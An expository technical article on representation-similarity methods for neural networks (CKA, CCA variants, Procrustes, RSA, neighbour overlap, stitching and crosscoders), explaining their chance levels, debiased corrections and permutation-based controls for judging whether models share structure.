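# Positive and negative controls for methods that compare neural network representations

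## The comparison tools and what counts as a control

A neural network passes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer has many neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Researchers compare these activations across networks, or across the layers of one network, to find out what they have in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists applications to training dynamics, the effects of width and depth, robustness, and copying a large model's skills into a smaller one. Since 2024, much of the interest has been in whether models trained on images and models trained on text converge on one way of representing the world.

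Most of these comparisons produce a score that means little by itself. A score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 is strong evidence that two networks have something in common if unrelated networks score 0.1 on the same inputs, but hardly any evidence if unrelated networks score 0.75. The top of the scale needs checking too, because if a tool gives two identical networks 0.8, that is the highest score it can give. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline".

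Researchers get their baselines from controls, which are cases where they know how much the representations share before they measure it. They derive some controls from mathematics and make others by shuffling the data, leaving a network untrained, retraining a network with only the random seed changed, editing a representation, planting features, or simulating recordings from a network they chose. The conclusions researchers can draw from a control depend on the tool they are testing, so this section describes the tools first.

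### Similarity indices

Each similarity index takes two matrices of activations, called representations, and returns one number. To get the first matrix, X, a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the activations of one layer, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second matrix, Y, comes from another layer or another network run on the same inputs. The rows of X and Y therefore correspond, but the columns don't, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary and the two layers may differ in width. The index has to compare X and Y despite this. The formulas below for CKA and the CCA family assume that the researcher has first subtracted each column's mean.

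Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoided the matching of neurons by comparing inputs with inputs. The product XXᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns, and each entry is the dot product of the activations for two inputs, which is large when the layer responds to both in the same way. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) treats the tables from X and Y as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

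CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two tables are proportional. Other measures of similarity between inputs can replace the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried a Gaussian one and got similar results in most of their experiments.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the neurons. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly over the n inputs, and calls that correlation ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the ones before, which gives ρ₂, and so on until the narrower layer, with p neurons, has no directions left. The mean is the score:

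mean CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Every direction counts equally here, including directions in which the layer barely varies and which may be mostly noise. Two variants deal with this differently. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first discards the low-variance directions of each representation, usually keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance, and then computes mean CCA on the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps all the correlations and takes a weighted average:

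PWCCA(X, Y) = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

In the weight αᵢ, hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons and xⱼ is the activation of X's neuron j over all inputs. A correlation therefore counts for more when its hᵢ accounts for a large part of the activity of X's neurons. The weights come from X alone, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA, like CCA, compares the principal directions of X and Y pair by pair, but weights each pair by the variance the two directions explain.

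Procrustes distance measures how far apart the representations remain after the best rotation (reflections included) of one onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The measure is a distance, so 0 is a perfect match and larger values mean less similarity. Some papers, including *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024), leave out the square root and so report the square of this distance.

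Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to compare sets of brain measurements. The researcher computes the distance between every two inputs in X, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

RSA is a family of methods, because researchers can choose both the distance and the correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared inputs by the Pearson correlation of their activation patterns, then compared the resulting lists for the two representations by rank correlation. Others use Euclidean distance for the first step.

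Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment (mKNN), drops the distances and keeps only the question of which inputs lie closest to which:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/nk) · Σᵢ |N(i; X) ∩ N(i; Y)|

N(i; X) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in X. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues turned to this index after CKA showed only a very weak trend of alignment, and they judged CKA's notion of alignment too strict for their purpose. The score depends heavily on k. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues note that it trivially approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set, because every input then becomes a neighbour of every other. Another version divides the number of common neighbours by the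 size of the union of the two sets instead of by k. With k = 10, five common neighbours score 0.5 by the formula above and 5/15, or 0.33, by this version.

Values from different indices are not comparable. For example, if two layers have one neuron each and their activations correlate at 0.8, mean CCA is 0.8 and linear CKA is 0.64, the square of the correlation. Procrustes distance, for which lower values mean greater similarity, is 0.63 when both activation vectors are scaled to length 1.

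### Changes that leave a score as it was

Each index treats some representations as the same even though their entries differ. Three kinds of change matter most. A rotation turns the cloud of activations without changing the distances between them. A rescaling multiplies every activation by one positive constant. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squash others, as long as it flattens none completely. The table combines the properties reported by Kornblith and colleagues with those in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

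| Index | Invertible linear map | Rotation | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mean CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged only if the first step keeps the same directions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| PWCCA | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
| Procrustes distance | Changes | Unchanged | Changes, unless both representations are first scaled to norm 1 |
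| RSA | Changes | Unchanged with Euclidean distance, changes with correlation across neurons | Unchanged |
| Neighbour overlap | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A rotation can change PWCCA even though it leaves the CCA correlations ρᵢ unchanged, because PWCCA's weights add up absolute values neuron by neuron and a rotation mixes the neurons. A rotation can also change RSA when the distance is a correlation across neurons, because computing that correlation subtracts each input's average activation, which singles out one direction in the space.

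Researchers disagree about which of these properties an index should have. Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to every invertible linear map, because the next layer of the network could undo such a map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues agree that it could, but object that the map affects training. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions seems meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that full linear invariance makes an index useless for layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They chose invariance to rotation and rescaling, which CKA has.

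The dispute affects the design of controls. Mean CCA gives a representation and its stretched copy a perfect score, while CKA should score them lower, and both indices are working as intended. Neighbour overlap is also unaffected by some changes that affect CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a nonlinear change to all distances leaves every neighbour set intact if it preserves their order, but can lower CKA.

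### Stitching

An index describes the activations and takes no account of what the rest of the network does with them. Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests that directly. The researcher takes the lower layers of one trained network, the sender, and the upper layers of another, the receiver, and freezes both. (The names vary. Balogh and Jelasity write "source" for the sender, and others write "front" and "end" models.) Between the two halves goes a small map T, and only T is trainable:

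stitched output for input x = upper layers of receiver( T( lower layers of sender(x) ) )

T is normally an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The same map applies at every position in convolutional image networks and to every token in transformers. Researchers keep T this simple so that it can translate between two sets of neurons without becoming a capable network itself. The usual score is the accuracy of the stitched network relative to that of the intact receiver.

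There are two main ways to fit T. Task-loss matching trains T on the labels of the task, adjusting it until the stitched network classifies as well as it can. Direct matching makes no use of labels. It picks the T that minimises the average of

‖ T( lower layers of sender(x) ) − lower layers of receiver(x) ‖

so that the upper layers get activations as close as possible to the ones they would normally get. Balogh and Jelasity solve this as a linear problem, with no gradient training at all. Direct matching also yields two scores for one fit: the error that remains, which describes geometry much as an index does, and the accuracy of the stitched network.

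Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that training T on labels can be too forgiving, because T may exploit irregularities in how the receiver reaches its decisions. Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that make no difference to the receiver's later layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already raised the concern about forgiveness in *Model Stitching*. They found that layers far apart in depth could be stitched together with high accuracy, and suspected that the trained map was finding other activations that happen to work instead of reproducing the activations the receiver normally gets.

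### Joint dictionaries

Similarity indices and stitching compare whole layers. Joint dictionaries are meant to identify which individual features two models share and which belong to only one of them. The method grew out of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept.

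Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to several layers or models at once. Their crosscoder reads the activations of models A and B for the same input x and computes a single list of latent activations, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Each model has its own decoder, a separate set of directions for turning that list back into activations:

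reconstruction of A = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴬ + bᴬ

reconstruction of B = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᴮ + bᴮ

The vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are the directions that latent i contributes in models A and B, and the two b terms are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty, Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), which keeps the number of active latents small. Later versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs.

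The lengths of the two direction vectors then serve to sort the latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the relative decoder norm:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, near 1 as exclusive to A, and near 0 as exclusive to B. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version, they call latents below 0.1 base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those above 0.9 chat-only. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. For example, a latent whose direction is three times as long in A as in B scores 0.75 with the first formula and 0.83 with the second.

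A length of zero in one model doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature. The penalty applies to length in each model separately, a design choice that encourages exclusive latents, according to a 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Minder and colleagues describe two ways a shared concept can end up labeled as exclusive. The penalty can shrink a weak but real contribution to zero, or the crosscoder can rebuild the concept in the second model from other latents.

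### Controls and errors

A positive control is a case known to contain sharing, which a sound tool must report. The simplest one compares a representation with itself. A slightly more demanding one compares it with a rotated copy. Every index in the table whose score is unaffected by rotation must treat the copy as a perfect match. A negative control is a case known to contain no sharing of the kind in question. The most common one re-pairs the inputs at random, so that row 5 of X, for example, is paired with the row of Y for a different picture. This removes any systematic link between X and Y without changing either representation on its own.

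A comparison method gives a false positive when it indicates sharing that is absent, and a false negative when it fails to detect sharing that is present. Both kinds of control are necessary because an index that always returned 1 would pass every positive control, and one that always returned 0 would pass every negative control.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" need care with joint dictionaries, because researchers often use these dictionaries to look for differences between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken look for concepts exclusive to one model, so they count a shared concept that the dictionary assigns to only one model as a false positive. When the goal is to find shared concepts, the same mistake is a false negative.

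Most tools return a number and leave the researcher to decide which values indicate that two networks share structure. Shi and colleagues argue that this decision requires specifying a relation among the inputs (such as distances or neighbour sets), a tolerance for disagreement, a scale set by the number of inputs and neighbours, and a protocol that covers preprocessing, the choice of layers and any correction for chance. A control tests all these choices together, so a control result obtained with 1,000 inputs and one fixed layer does not show that the same index works with 100 inputs and the best-scoring pair of layers.

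Some controls need no threshold because they check only how a tool ranks layers by similarity. The layer identification test of Kornblith and colleagues uses two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values. For each layer in one network, the tool should rate the layer at the same depth in the other network as the most similar. Balogh and Jelasity add a version that should be trivial to pass, in which the tool must rate each layer of a single network as more similar to itself than to any other layer. A tool can pass such tests even if all its scores are far too high, as long as their order is right.

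### Where the known answer comes from

Most pairs of real networks have no correct similarity score to check against. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the many ways models can differ. Two image classifiers might be equally accurate but differ in robustness, in whether they rely on texture or shape, or in their training data. No single ranking of pairs by similarity captures all of these differences.

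The ReSi benchmark establishes ground truth for specific cases rather than in general, and it does so in two ways. One is grounding by prediction, which uses the models' outputs. If two models give different predictions, their representations should differ too, and a good similarity index should track how much the predictions disagree. This requires no theory of what the models learned, but the disagreement might come from the final classifier rather than the representation beneath it. Matching outputs also don't make a pair of models a positive control, because two models can produce the same outputs from quite different representations, as the survey by Klabunde and colleagues explains.

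Grounding by design starts from how the researcher made the models. The researcher builds groups of networks that ought to be alike within a group and different between groups, for instance by giving each group different training labels, and then requires

similarity within a group > similarity between groups

for every comparison. This requires no knowledge of what any particular score means, but it does require that training had the intended effect. The ReSi team checked this against the models' accuracy on validation data and adjusted the set-up where necessary. They concede that they "cannot fully control what models learn", and that two models with identical behaviour may still work differently inside.

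Controls by design therefore vary in how certain the correct answer is. For a rotated copy, the answer is certain because it follows from algebra. For a network trained to rely on a planted feature, the answer is only as certain as the evidence that the network relies on that feature. For two networks that differ only in their random initialization, the answer is only an expectation. Kornblith and colleagues call it an intuitive notion that such networks should be similar, and the layer identification test builds on that intuition. If an index fails the test, the index may be poor, or the two networks may really have arranged their layers differently.

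### Three meanings of "shared"

Anyone designing a control also has to specify what kind of sharing is present or absent. The weakest kind is statistical dependence, which means that one network's activations for an input carry information about the other's. Random re-pairing tests for this. Gröger and colleagues define their null hypothesis as the absence of any relationship between X and Y beyond the statistics of each taken alone. CKA is a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that Gretton and colleagues devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The linear version of CKA picks up only linear correlation, so a score of 0 does not establish independence. Even two networks that have learned nothing will usually have dependent activations when they process the same pictures, because both respond to the contents of those pictures.

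A stronger claim is that two representations hold the same information. Taken literally, this is too easy to satisfy. Kornblith and colleagues point out that in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so all layers would count as equivalent. Working definitions therefore restrict how the information may be extracted. Mean CCA and direct matching allow a linear map. CKA and Procrustes distance also require the geometry to agree. Shi and colleagues rank such criteria by strength. If two representations agree on all distances between inputs, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every neighbour set, but agreement on neighbour sets guarantees neither of the others. In their view, recent studies of the same pretrained models reached conflicting conclusions because the studies applied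 criteria of different strength.

The strongest claim is that two networks use what they share in the same way. Two networks can depend on the same feature but use it differently, as latents in a joint dictionary illustrate. Lindsey and colleagues treat a feature as the same in two models if it is active on the same inputs. When they compared the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from, the two models' directions for a shared latent were closely aligned in almost all cases. But for a few thousand latents the alignment was very low or even negative, and the researchers suspected that the model had come to use an old concept in a new way after fine-tuning.

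Stitching comes closest to measuring use, but "use" can mean either compatibility or reliance on the same cues. Suppose that in some set of pictures every square is red and every circle is blue. One network learns to classify by colour and another by shape. Both representations separate the two classes, so a simple map can connect them and the stitched network may perform well. Smith, Mannering and Marcu reported a result of this sort in *Functional alignment can mislead* (2025), for networks trained to rely on different visual cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues agree that the high score is misleading, because they hold that functional similarity should mean reliance on similar cues. But the score is correct for an engineer who only wants to know whether one network's parts will run in another. The colour and shape networks are therefore a negative control for reliance on the same cue and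 a positive control for compatibility, and a researcher has to choose between those readings before calling the high score an error.

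## Scores that mathematics fixes in advance

Two tables of unrelated random numbers make a negative control that requires no trained network. For most indices, probability theory gives the average score of such a pair, which is the index's chance level. For several popular indices, this level is far above 0 and depends on the number of inputs and the width of the layers.

### More neurons than inputs

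The most extreme case concerns indices that stay the same under every invertible linear map, such as mean CCA. Suppose that s is an index of this kind, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Suppose also that X and Y each have n rows and p columns, with p at least as large as n, and that both have rank n, meaning that no input's row of activations is a weighted sum of the other rows. Kornblith and colleagues proved that in this case

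s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every Z. Their proof constructs a linear map that turns X into Y. Add p − n extra rows to X, all at right angles to the rows already there, to get a square invertible matrix X′. Do the same to Y to get Y′. Now let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because both factors are. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since Y is a linear transformation of X, the index must give both the same score.

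If Z is X itself, the theorem gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X), so a table of random numbers scores as high against X as X does against itself. The negative and positive controls then give the same result, and the index carries no information. More inputs would help, but there may not be enough of them. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples.

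Subtracting the column means removes one dimension, so all the canonical correlations in CCA equal 1 once the width reaches n − 1, where n is the number of inputs, whatever the data. Gröger and colleagues simulated independent random representations and found that mean CCA peaks when the width d is about equal to n. It then falls as n/d, because the sum of correlations stops growing while the number of neurons it is divided by keeps rising. PWCCA stays near its maximum. In the same simulations, SVCCA scores barely changed with width, because the method first reduced each representation to a small, fixed number of directions.

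### The chance level of CCA

Narrower layers are safer, but the trouble doesn't stop suddenly at n − 1. The average of the squared canonical correlations has a simple form, which Kornblith and colleagues write as

mean squared CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p

The columns of Q_X are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as X's neurons, and Q_Y does the same for Y. After centring, all these vectors lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Take one column of Q_X. Its contribution to the sum is the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by Y's neurons. If Y is unrelated to X, that space is a random choice of p directions out of n − 1. The column's squared length of 1 spreads evenly over all n − 1 directions on average, so the expected contribution is p/(n − 1). Averaging over the columns leaves

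chance level of mean squared CCA = p/(n − 1)

If the layers differ in width, p is the width of the wider one. Two unrelated layers with 500 neurons each, compared on 1,000 inputs, score about 0.5. Mean CCA scores at least as high, because a correlation between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. Lowering the squared version to 0.05 would take about 10,000 inputs. Keeping only 50 directions of each layer, as SVCCA might, also lowers it to about 0.05 with the original 1,000 inputs.

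### The chance level of CKA

Linear CKA is outside the width theorem, since stretching a representation changes its score. It still has a high chance level when layers are wide. Let X and Y have d neurons each, and let every activation be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², adds up d² squared dot products, each between a neuron of X and an unrelated neuron of Y. Each square averages about n, so the numerator is about nd². The denominator involves ‖XᵀX‖², which contains about d² terms of the same size for pairs of different neurons. It also contains d terms in which a neuron meets itself, and each of these is about n². The total is nd² + n²d, or nd(n + d), and the same goes for Y. Dividing gives

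chance level of linear CKA ≈ nd² / nd(n + d) = d/(n + d)

With 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, this is 4,096/(4,096 + 1,024), or 0.80. With 10,000 inputs it falls to 0.29. The smaller number of inputs is realistic, because Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures to argue that vision and language models converge.

For layers of different widths d₁ and d₂, the approximation becomes √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))). Smilde and colleagues derived an almost identical formula in 2008 for the RV coefficient, which is statisticians' name for linear CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that the score will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range,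 and they found that ordinary CKA depends heavily on width. The score approaches 1 only when both matrices have far more columns than rows.

In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random activation vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ then both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each input's vector is multiplied by itself, and small numbers everywhere else. CKA measures the angle between the two tables, so their diagonals alone are enough to produce a high score.

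Real activations usually have a lower floor than random numbers of the same width, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. An exact result covers them. If a researcher re-pairs the inputs of two representations at random, the average of linear CKA over all possible re-pairings is

√(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1), with PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of a representation. The participation ratio (PR) counts these directions, giving less weight to minor ones. If 20 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is 20. If one direction carries 90 per cent of the variance and 99 others split the remainder equally, PR is about 1.2. Shi and colleagues prove the formula for CKA. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) gives the same formula for the RV coefficient and traces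 it to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) uses a different method, integrating over rotations.

The random table with 4,096 columns and 1,024 rows has a participation ratio of about 818, and dividing this by 1,023 again gives a floor of 0.80. A trained layer of the same width with a participation ratio of 20 has a floor of only 0.02. So d/(n + d) can greatly overstate the chance level of a real network, and the layer's width alone isn't enough to tell by how much.

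Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared image models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 pictures. Models within a family differed only in width. The score a pair had to exceed to count as better than chance rose with the two models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. Noise of equal strength in all directions can also raise the chance-level score, because it spreads the variance out and increases the participation ratio. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding such noise to a language model's averaged activations raised ordinary CKA, even though the noise could only obscure what the representations had in common.

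### Neighbour overlap and RSA

The chance level of neighbour overlap takes one line to derive. Pick an input and one of its k nearest neighbours in X. If Y is unrelated, that neighbour is equally likely to hold any of the n − 1 places in Y's ranking, so the probability that it is among Y's top k is

k/(n − 1)

The neighbour-overlap score expected by chance is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024, regardless of layer width. Dividing by the union of the two neighbour sets instead of by k roughly halves this chance level, because a single common neighbour then scores 1/19 instead of 1/10.

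Gröger and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because a researcher can choose k and hold it constant, while each model's architecture determines its width. But the low floor makes small scores hard to interpret. Inputs are not quite independent, since they can be each other's neighbours, but if they were, chance scores would stay within about 0.001 of their average in most trials. A score of 0.03 would then be overwhelming evidence of some relationship, even though the two models would agree on fewer than one neighbour in thirty.

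RSA also has a chance level near 0. It uses only distances between different inputs, so no diagonal entries inflate the score, and computing a correlation removes the average distance. Procrustes distance has no similar correction, and when Gröger and colleagues turned it into a similarity score, the score changed with width much as CKA does.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

All these chance levels apply to two layers chosen in advance. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the models have L₁ and L₂ layers, the reported score is the maximum of M = L₁L₂ scores, and the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

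Gröger and colleagues bound the effect as follows. Suppose that the scores of unrelated layers vary around an average μ, and that large upward deviations are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that one given pair exceeds μ + t is then at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of the M pairs does so is at most M times as large, and this holds even if the pairs are not independent. The product drops below 1 only once t is greater than

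σ√(2 ln M)

Chance can therefore lift the maximum above μ by up to about σ√(2 log M), and independent normal scores come close to this limit when M is large. The limit is 3.2σ for two 12-layer models and 3.8σ for two 40-layer models. In real networks, neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers the effective number of comparisons. In a simulation with independent layers, eight times as many neurons as inputs and no shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found clearly higher maximum CKA scores with 128 layers than with 2.

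The size of this effect depends on σ, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. For neighbour overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.001 under the independence assumption above, so the best of 1,600 layer pairs would score about 0.0135 by chance instead of 0.0098. That is about 38% higher, but the absolute difference is only about 0.0037.

A bigger problem for ordinary CKA is that layers differ in participation ratio and therefore in chance level, whereas the bound assumes one average for all pairs. A search for the maximum is therefore more likely to pick pairs with high chance levels. Shi and colleagues examined four families of language models and used shuffling to estimate how high the maximum had to be to beat chance. This threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. For three of the families, they had predicted the threshold from the activations of single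 models before computing any score that involved the new models. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair.

### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation of CKA comes from the diagonals of the two tables, the remedy is to leave them out. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper, building on an estimator by Song and colleagues, and Murphy and colleagues urge researchers comparing networks with brains to adopt it. The calculation starts from the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ and sets every diagonal entry to 0. It then centres each remaining entry aᵢⱼ with slightly altered divisors,

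ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and keeps the diagonal at 0. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting tables. It can be negative, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Shi and colleagues prove that under random re-pairing of n inputs, debiased CKA has an average of exactly 0 and a mean square of 2/(n(n − 3)), whatever the widths or participation ratios. A typical chance deviation is therefore 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs and 0.014 with 100. Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with up to 250,000 columns and found that debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, adding noise also did not raise debiased CKA.

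The correction changes what researchers would conclude from brain data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 kinds of object. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and a face-selective area in the left hemisphere had 112. If both regions contained only random noise, ordinary CKA with any given network layer would be about twice as high for the visual cortex as for the face area. With the real recordings, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher than after the researchers had shuffled the pictures. Debiased CKA was near 0 for the shuffled data and positive but small for the correct pairing in several regions. Early visual areas were most similar to early network layers, as previous work had reported. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed no similarity. This may be a fault of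 the recordings, since Murphy and colleagues expect cleaner data to reveal some.

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs but not for having too few neurons. An electrode array picks up a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, and the researcher usually wants to know about the whole area. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average:

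expected score ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons recorded, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the complete populations. The denominator of CKA is too large for a reason similar to the diagonal problem. It compares each sample of neurons with itself, so it includes terms that pair each neuron with itself. The numerator compares two separate samples and has no such terms.

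Chun and colleagues checked this on a positive control. Each simulated neuron responded to a random weighted sum of 300 independent stimulus components, and both populations drew their weights from the same distribution, so the complete populations have a CKA of exactly 1. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula gives a debiased CKA of only 0.40. Their estimator, which also leaves out the products of a neuron with itself, recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons. It keeps a slight bias because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased result.

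The neuron correction is less clearly appropriate for an artificial network, where a researcher can record the whole layer. Gröger and colleagues tested debiased CKA and the estimator of Chun and colleagues on simulated layers that contained a shared signal plus independent noise. The latter stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. The scores differ because debiased CKA measures the similarity of the recorded neurons, including their noise, while the other estimates the similarity for an unlimited population of such neurons, in which independent noise averages out.

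Neither correction accounts for the search over layers. If the debiased scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 1,600 would still be about 0.005 by chance with 1,024 inputs, and about 0.055 with 100.

### Partly shared representations

Mathematics thus fixes the score of a perfect match and, for most indices, the score of an unrelated pair. Real networks are somewhere in between. Gröger and colleagues analyse a simple intermediate case, in which each input has a shared random signal u and two private ones, v and w, all with d independent components:

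x = √ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · v

y = √ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · w

With ρ = 0.5, half the variance of every neuron is shared. Linear CKA equals ρ², or 0.25, when the number of inputs is unlimited. With a fixed number of inputs, ordinary CKA rises towards 1 as the layers widen, so it is inflated for related representations as well as unrelated ones.

Even with unlimited inputs, scores other than 0.25 are also defensible for this pair. Mean CCA gives 0.5, because every canonical correlation equals ρ. The two networks could also share half their variance by having half of their neurons identical and the other half unrelated, all with equal variance. Mean CCA would still be 0.5, but linear CKA would also be 0.5. If the identical neurons had ten times the variance of the others, linear CKA would rise to 0.99 and mean CCA would stay at 0.5.

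Each of these values follows exactly from the formulas once we specify what the networks share, but no theorem establishes any one of them as the correct score for half-shared representations. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has "no ground-truth scale". Even without sampling error, a CKA of 0.5 could mean that two networks share half their neurons and nothing else, or that every neuron in one correlates at 0.71 with a counterpart in the other.

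## Shuffled pairings and the claim that models converge

Without a formula for an index's chance level, a researcher can measure it by re-pairing the inputs at random. This gives a negative control with the same widths, variances and outliers as the original pair of networks. The scores from many such shuffles form the permutation null. Gröger and colleagues used this null to correct similarity scores, then applied the correction to the field's best-known claim, that AI models are converging on one way of representing the world. Three other groups have since disputed how much of that claim is still supported.

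### From a shuffle to a calibrated score

Suppose that X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same n inputs, and that their similarity score is s. The correction has five steps:

1. Keep X as it is and put the rows of Y in random order.
2. Compute the index again. Repeat the shuffle and the computation K times, usually between 200 and 500.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores and the observed score s into one list, lowest first. The threshold τ is the entry at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives, usually 0.05.
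4. Compute the p-value: p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
5. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With 200 shuffles, the threshold is the 191st lowest of 201 scores, so s exceeds it only if s is among the ten highest. If the two representations are unrelated, the true pairing is effectively another random pairing, and s is equally likely to take any of the 201 places. The probability of a false positive is then at most 10/201, just under 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the activations. With K shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(K + 1), which is about 0.005 for 200 shuffles and 0.002 for 500.

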